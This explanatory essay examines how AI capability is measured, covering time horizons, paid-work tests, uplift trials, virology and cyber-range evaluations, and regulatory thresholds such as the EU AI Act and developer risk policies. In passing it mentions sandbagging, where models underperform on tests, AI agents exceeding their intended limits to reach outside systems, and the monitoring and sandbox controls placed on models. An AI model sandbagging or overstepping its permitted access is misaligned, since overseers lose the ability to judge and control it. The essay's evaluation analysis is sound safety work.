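Lewis's own explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. He can recall an answer from the times tables almost instantly, but would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral mathematics exam. Few people would conclude that a mathematics student is thousands of times more capable than he is. If equal steps in difficulty multiply the time people need, models that improve at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing horizon. Lewis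 also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a score about six percentage points higher on METR's tasks.

The horizon can be defended as a measure of usefulness because employers pay for time. A firm that could once hand a model five-hour jobs and can now hand it 12-hour jobs has gained something measured in hours, whether or not the model is "twice as capable" in any deeper sense. Lewis grants that this argument is reasonable, and he considers economic measures the least bad available. But he doubts that the horizon is a good economic measure, because being able to do eight-hour tasks is not the same as being able to do a day's work. He compares using it to estimating a footballer's transfer value from sprint times.

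Hours are the right unit for judging whether a model could carry out a week-long intrusion into a computer network without help, because the assessor needs to know how the model performs on tasks of that length. They are less useful for judging whether progress has sped up, because a chart of hours and a chart of the logarithm of hours give different impressions of the same data.

### Tests of paid work

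Another approach is to give models work that people are paid to do and have people judge the result. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

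The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month later. Its 240 projects come from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The projects include animation, architecture, video and data analysis, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

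In the first results, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Both figures are a year old, and models have since improved. OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 as early as December 2025. The original figures are still useful for comparing the tests because they come from models of about the same age.

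Part of the gap comes from sampling. GDPval includes only occupations that involve mostly digital work, and it consists mainly of office documents that a computer can produce from full instructions. The Remote Labor Index has more projects with unusual file formats and visual work, which agents found difficult. Its projects are also longer, with an average of about 29 hours and a median of about 11.5, while GDPval tasks average around seven hours.

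Length matters because one bad part can spoil a whole project. If a model did each part acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a ten-part project acceptably less than 3% of the time.

The grading differs too. A win on GDPval means that an expert preferred the model's work, perhaps because it was better presented. A winning report could still need a day of corrections. Two human graders also agreed only about 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index measures whether the client would accept the work. Neither test includes questions to the client or rounds of revision, so both leave out part of what people are paid for.

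A headline such as "AI matches professionals on half of tasks" would accurately describe the GDPval results but would be badly misleading about freelance projects. The tests use more natural units than an exam, but their scores still depend on which tasks their makers chose.

### What happens when people use the models

Uplift studies avoid much of this by measuring people's work directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, reports one such study with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task.

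The experts took 19% longer when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The result applies only to a few experts using tools from early 2025. It also fits METR's warning about context, because a horizon measured against newcomers is weak evidence about people who have worked on a project for years.

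METR repeated the experiment with later tools. The original developers who returned were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers did not submit the tasks where AI helps most, as they no longer wanted to do them without it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes time hard to measure. If three agents work for an hour while the developer answers email, it is unclear how much time each task took. METR is therefore changing the design of the experiment.

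Lewis points out that the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's uplift estimates went only from roughly −20% to roughly +20%. So a fivefold rise in one natural metric came with a modest and uncertain rise in another.

Asking people directly is quicker but unreliable, as the first trial showed. In informal polls and interviews for METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) also gives a less subjective measure, scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

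These two figures could both be correct, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to run. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

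A similar gap appears across the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* An assessor could therefore find a much larger effect by counting lines of code than by counting downloads. Releases and downloads can miss some benefits, since extra code may prove useful later and useful internal tools may never be released publicly. But writing code is only one step in producing software, and doing it faster does little to shorten the time needed to decide what to build, review the code and find users.

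### Coverage, cost and delay

Real-world units make a measure easier to understand, but they don't make it broader. METR's time horizon has fairly narrow coverage, although people often treat it as a measure of general AI progress. The trial with 16 developers is narrower still. GDPval covers the widest range of occupations, but its unit, a win rate against professionals, is the least natural of the three. Vaintrob's third premise, that people are bad at making natural metrics of general ability, therefore still holds, since the natural metrics that work best are not general.

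Time horizons are also slow and expensive to measure. METR says that the runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but that setting up access, fixing faults and checking for cheating usually bring the total to at least one or two weeks. It doesn't test every model, and in August 2026 its list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Timing people on tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. Four people who each spend a month on one task work about 640 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $64,000 for a single task. Fifty such tasks would cost $3.2 million, and some people might not finish. The work would take at least a month, and finding and testing suitable tasks would add more time.

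Productivity trials are also difficult because the tools change while the trial is running. Similar trials can be run outside software, for example in laboratory biology, but there too newer models are likely to have replaced the ones tested by the time a careful result is available. An assessor who has to decide within days of a model's completion will usually have its benchmark scores, perhaps a time horizon with a wide uncertainty interval, and uplift results from an earlier model.

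## Narrow tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures a skill that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or solving problems in a virology laboratory. These tests are narrow, like a Go rating, but designers choose the tasks for their connection to harm. Outperforming virologists on virology questions is more informative about risk than superhuman play at Go, but an assessor still has to make several inferences to get from the test score to a conclusion about harm, and any of them could be wrong.

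### The inferences between a score and harm

Suppose a model does very well on a test of hacking skills. To conclude that releasing it would be dangerous, an assessor has to make three inferences:

- From score to skill: the model can really do this kind of work.
- From skill to success in real conditions: the model, or someone using it, could break into a network that belongs to a real organisation.
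- From success to harm: people would attempt such attacks, and the attacks would do serious damage that would not have happened anyway.

Contamination or faulty scoring can make a model look more skilled than it is, as happened with coding benchmarks. A poor harness or a model's refusal to attempt the tasks can have the opposite effect.

A model that has the skill being tested may still fail at the real job, which usually needs other skills that the test leaves out. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests, even though they were not trying to stop the model. An attacker also has to deal with people trying to stop the attack.

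How much harm a dangerous capability causes depends partly on how often people attempt attacks, which a test of a model can't measure. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, there are 10 break-ins. Suppose AI then lowers the cost of an attempt, so attackers make 20,000 a year and 0.5% succeed. There are now 100 break-ins, but an assessor who looked only at success rates would think the danger had fallen.

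A very low score can support a firmer conclusion than a high one. If an attack requires a certain skill, a model that lacks the skill can't carry out the attack alone. A high score shows only that the model has one of the things the attack requires. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. The best models also no longer score low on many biology and cyber security tests.

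### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests knowledge of laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore covers knowledge that an ordinary researcher needs and a malicious one might also use.

Experts find the test very hard. Götting and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, reported that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert baseline of 21.1% for the questions that don't require images, and places a language model called Beam among the best performers on them. These make up only 107 of the 279 questions, and the report warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test.

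A set of 107 questions is large enough for this comparison. A model with a true score of 45% would score within about 9 points of that 19 times out of 20, so luck could hardly explain a lead of more than 20 points over the experts. Other tests give similar results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models now do better than experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and at writing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

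The low human baseline makes these comparisons look more alarming than they should. A virologist who gets four out of five questions wrong may still run a successful laboratory, because in practice they can look at the results, try again and ask a colleague. The scores are also not direct evidence that a model could help someone else do laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly describes the VCT as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

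### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that models the main part of producing a virus.

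The researchers chose the language models partly for their high scores on the VCT and similar benchmarks, and ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. If benchmark scores were a good guide to how much a model helps beginners, the group with AI should have done much better. The researchers assumed it would when they planned the trial, and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted the same.

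| Share completing the core sequence | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by the panel | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The observed percentages represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

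The trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

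Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance.

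The interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times. It is too wide for an assessor to conclude either that the models raised success by 40% or that they didn't help, although the headline percentages seem to suggest they didn't. The interval does make a very large average effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for people and models like those in the trial.

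The results may not apply to people with more training. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice a wrong answer or may not know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, or might already know most of what it could offer. The trial can't show which, because it excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

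The models used also limit the findings. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. These models often gave incorrect details on one of the tasks, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst a leading model could do.

The low success rate with AI is more certain than the ratio between the groups. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13% for the success rate. The great majority of novices with mid-2025 models would therefore fail under these conditions, even though at least one of those models had scored twice as high as virologists on the VCT. The conditions were also easier in some respects than those of a real project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory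 or join the separate tasks into one process.

### Isolated hacking challenges and a 32-step attack

Tests in cyber security can come much closer to the real activity, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the answer, and each challenge tests a fairly specific skill. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these challenges are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems and poorly represent the monitoring an attacker would face.

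AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level isolated challenges and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the first result for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds the results from May.

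| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If a model's success rate stayed at 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

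These results would have been hard to predict from the isolated challenges. If every step of the attack had been as hard as an expert challenge, a model with a 73% chance at each would have completed all 32 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. Most of the steps were evidently much easier. To complete the attack 30% of the time, a model needs an average success rate of about 96% per step, and raising this to about 98% would double the completion rate. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model gets one try at each. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a large difference to a long attack, even though it would hardly change a score for isolated challenges.

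By May the isolated challenges were also becoming too easy. AISI's suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task, compared with 100 million on the ranges. It uses the lower limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The lower limit makes models from different dates comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could get from the models.

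Cooling Tower also shows why a low score can be misleading. The range simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the model completed the range a month later.

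Neither range had active defenders. Both had few of the usual security tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

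### A simulation with stronger defences

AISI then built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the hardest of them has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

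The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Zero Energy removes some of the objections to the earlier ranges, but several remain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

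The absence of a security team matters because the attacks were slow. The median successful attempt took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a security team had a 10% chance of stopping the attack in each hour, the faster model would finish about 20% of the time and the slower one about 1%. Both models completed the range every time, but they could perform very differently against a defended network.

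AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a larger budget or a better harness might improve the results, but it would be wrong about their success against real organisations, where they would face defenders and lack the mistaken starting position. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, saying that the results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

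### Evidence from real software and real attacks

Some tests use real products instead of simulated companies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, describes giving models security objectives on current software and hardware, without planting any weakness. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. These results are better evidence that a skill works outside prepared exercises, but attacking a product in a laboratory is still easier than attacking an organisation that uses it and watches for intruders.

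AISI also used several models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks its staff found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff were skilled and knew the platform, so this shows that the models can help experts find faults, but it is little evidence of what the models could do alone.

The harness can change the results of these tests as much as it does in chess. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get in an attack on a defended network without any supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. But according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the ranking disappeared when an inexpensive program was added, and attackers could use such programs too.

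Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026) mentions that AI agents also went beyond their intended limits during 2026 and gained access to outside systems. These incidents show that the skills can carry over from tests to real systems in at least some cases. They don't show how often this would happen, because the known cases are not a random sample of attempts and the systems may have been easy targets.

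There is also some evidence about harm from AI-assisted attacks. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in these attacks since September 2026, and that some interrupted services or compromised systems. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that organisations told the NCSC of more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of this increase could come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

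The NCSC found that these attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers could not. AI changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. A test such as Zero Energy, which measures whether a model can solve a very hard problem, is poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. A mediocre model that makes thousands of cheap attempts against badly maintained systems could do more damage than an excellent model that few people can use.

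### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. Governments therefore want to know how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skills of the best closed ones, since defenders can use that time to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. On 70 isolated tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most capable closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

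Measuring how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones avoids some of Vaintrob's objections to benchmark scales. AISI only has to find an older closed model that performs about equally well, which doesn't require an interval scale. But the amount of progress made in a month can change. If closed models start to improve twice as fast, an open-weight model that stays four months behind will be further behind in ability.

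AISI treats its comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it notes that a model may stall on one because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models. It does not predict that future open-weight models will match the large recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it says the results support no inferences about other capabilities. For example, the results would be the same whether an open-weight model was two months or two years behind in virology.

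Even within cyber security, the gap depends on the test. AISI and its US counterpart later tested how well another open-weight model, Kimi K3, could develop attacks on weaknesses in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading US models.

### Which inferences the evidence supports

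In biology, test scores are good evidence that a model can answer practical questions in writing. The evidence that this skill leads to success in a laboratory is much weaker. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed with or without AI, and the researchers could not determine how much the models helped. The result could be different with trained users or newer models. Neither the question-based tests nor the trial measured whether success in the laboratory would lead to harm, so an assessor needs other evidence for that.

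In cyber security, several kinds of test support the conclusion that models with high scores have the skills being tested. There is good evidence that these skills would lead to success in real conditions against small, unmonitored networks, and partial evidence that they would against real software. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for organisations with a capable security team. Real attacks show that AI already contributes to some harm, though mostly by making attacks faster and cheaper, which the hardest tests are not designed to measure.

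Vaintrob's preference for limited conclusions that she can trust suits AISI's open-weight comparison very well, because the comparison measured hacking skill, which was what the question was about. It suits the VCT less well, because the score is a trustworthy measure of knowledge but the regulator is asking what people could do with that knowledge. The only large trial so far left most of that question open.

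## Choosing metrics for a risk decision

No metric is best for every decision about risk, because different decisions depend on different properties of a score. A regulator might want to rank several models, follow a trend, show that a model is dangerous, or show that it isn't.

To rank models, a metric only has to put them in the right order. An index does this well for models released years apart, but if the decision concerns one activity, such as finding software flaws, a test of that activity is better. Tracking a trend is harder because equal gains in score must represent equal gains in ability throughout the period. Chess ratings meet this condition, but an index meets it only if its modelling assumptions hold.

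A single demonstration can show that a danger is present. If a model takes over a realistic network without help, its scores in law and chemistry don't matter. Showing that a danger is absent is much harder, because the assessor has to consider every way the model could do serious harm. A failed attempt doesn't prove inability either, since the harness may have been poor or the model may have done worse than it could. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) cites research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging.

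### An invented example

Suppose a regulator has to judge 1,000 new models, 100 of which are dangerous. All the figures in this example are invented. The regulator can use either a narrow test or a broad screen, and a model "fails" if the result indicates danger.

The narrow test checks for known routes to harm, such as attacking networks. Of the 100 dangerous models, 60 could cause harm through these routes, and the test catches 57 of those (95%). It misses all 40 of the other dangerous models and fails 45 of the 900 safe ones (5%). The broad screen, a cut-off on a capability index, catches 80 of the dangerous models but fails 270 of the safe ones (30%).

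| | Narrow test | Broad screen |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 57 | 80 |
| Safe models that fail | 45 | 270 |
| Chance that a failing model is dangerous | 56% | 23% |
| Dangerous models that pass | 43 | 20 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 630 |
| Chance that a passing model is dangerous | 4.8% | 3.1% |

More than half the models that fail the narrow test are dangerous, so it is the better test for confirming danger. The broad screen is better for ruling danger out, although a model that passes it still has about a 3% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before screening.

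In general, if a share p of all models is dangerous, and a test catches a share s of those and fails a share f of the safe ones, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The broad screen is better than the narrow test at ruling out danger, however common dangerous models are. This comparison depends only on the ratio (1 − s)/(1 − f), where lower is better, and the ratio is 0.45 for the narrow test and 0.29 for the broad screen. But if half of all models were dangerous, passing either test would not be reassuring, because 31% of the models that passed the narrow test and 22% of those that passed the broad screen would be dangerous.

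If the narrow test covered enough routes to harm to include 90% of the dangerous models instead of 60%, only 1.7% of the models that passed it would be dangerous, and it would be better than the broad screen for both excluding and confirming danger. The two are equally good at excluding danger when the narrow test covers about 77% of the dangerous models. If it covered less than about 14%, the broad screen would be better even for confirming danger.

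Coverage is also the figure the regulator is least able to measure. Testers can check the 95% by running the test on models they already know have the skill, but to check the 60% coverage figure they would need a list of every route to harm, including those nobody has thought of.

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The narrow test misses 23 more dangerous models than the broad screen, and the broad screen fails 225 more safe ones. If the regulator restricts every model that fails, the broad screen is the better choice when missing a dangerous model is more than about ten times as bad as restricting a safe one.

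### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which assessors evaluate with technical tools that include indicators and benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

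As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold.

The criteria in Annex XIII are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
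- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Nearly all of these are broad measures, and none tests a particular dangerous skill. This makes sense because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Deciding whether a model is among the most advanced requires ranking models, and indexes are fairly good for that.

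Compute is an even broader measure than an index. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and training on benchmark questions doesn't change it much. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ two years earlier, and the new model would fall at the edge of the presumption.

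Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's research centre, expect benchmarks to be fundamentally important in classifying models under Article 51. Their review of about 110 critical studies lists gaming, weak construct validity and "unknown unknowns" among the systemic flaws of benchmarking. Better benchmarks could rank models more accurately without revealing a danger that nobody has designed a test for.

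Once a model is in this class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it for systemic risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Act therefore uses broad measures mainly to decide which models need closer evaluation.

### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes a threshold based on a particular skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra might reach this level. After more evidence and evaluations, it announced on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached it.

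A narrow test suits this threshold because the company has to decide whether a danger is present. A model that repeatedly breaks into well-protected systems has shown most of what the definition requires. The definition still leaves room for judgement, since "many" and "well-protected" aren't defined numerically.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its use of compute. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for each stage of a model's life, including sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. These controls make the company less dependent on a single test result just before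 release, which is useful because the test might miss something.

Other developers may track different dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that cyber risks are not among the company's core threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. A regulator who compared the two companies by how many thresholds their models had crossed would partly be comparing which dangers each company tracks.

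### The survey about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This was its test for an AI research capability level called ASL-4, and it wanted to show that the model had not reached that level.

A low score can help to exclude a capability, but once models start to pass the test, the result is weak evidence either way, because a model may be able to do the test tasks but not the whole job. According to the system card (the technical document published with the model) quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), this had happened to most of Anthropic's automated tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, gives the example of a task where the limit was a 100-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness.

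Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company drew its conclusion from the answers.

Eleven of 16 people chose the answer that indicated the lowest risk. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15, with one answer missing. METR (2026) considered this a significant fault in the original report, and Anthropic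 was expected to correct it.

The wording of the answers was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen this option, and the survey would have looked reassuring. A larger sample would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

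METR also thought that the survey might have encouraged low answers. Its title and introduction mentioned ruling out ASL-4, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries of those messages. Staff may also be poor judges of what a model can do for them, as METR had found in its trial with experienced developers. In the system card, staff estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests wide disagreement.

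METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, largely for reasons from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own evaluation of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

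The problem also got worse with later models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated and that the company was less confident in rating the risk as low.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

METR also objected to the case for Opus 4.6, arguing that AI could speed up progress enormously even if it can't replace researchers. It might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people choose the direction of the research.

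Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, covers this possibility. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress, provided it is plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and continuing the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

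This threshold concerns a trend rather than a single model, so a test of one dangerous skill can't measure it. Anthropic and METR have therefore used a broad metric, Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR's estimate is 1.9, and the threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval around it, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) puts it at about 1.7 before recent internal models were added and about 1.9 afterwards. An outsider who could see only the released models would have found weaker evidence of acceleration.

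The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Suppose an index averaged a rise of 14 points a year before AI helped much with research, but rose by 18 points a year in its fastest sustained period. If it now rises by 30 points a year, progress is 2.1 times as fast as the average and 1.7 times as fast as the best period. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with both the fastest extended progress and the pace it would expect without significant AI help, which makes the threshold harder to meet.

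Lewis's objection to the intervals on Epoch AI's index also applies to Anthropic's version, which makes a doubling on either index hard to measure. A different curve could make the acceleration look larger or smaller without changing the order of the models.

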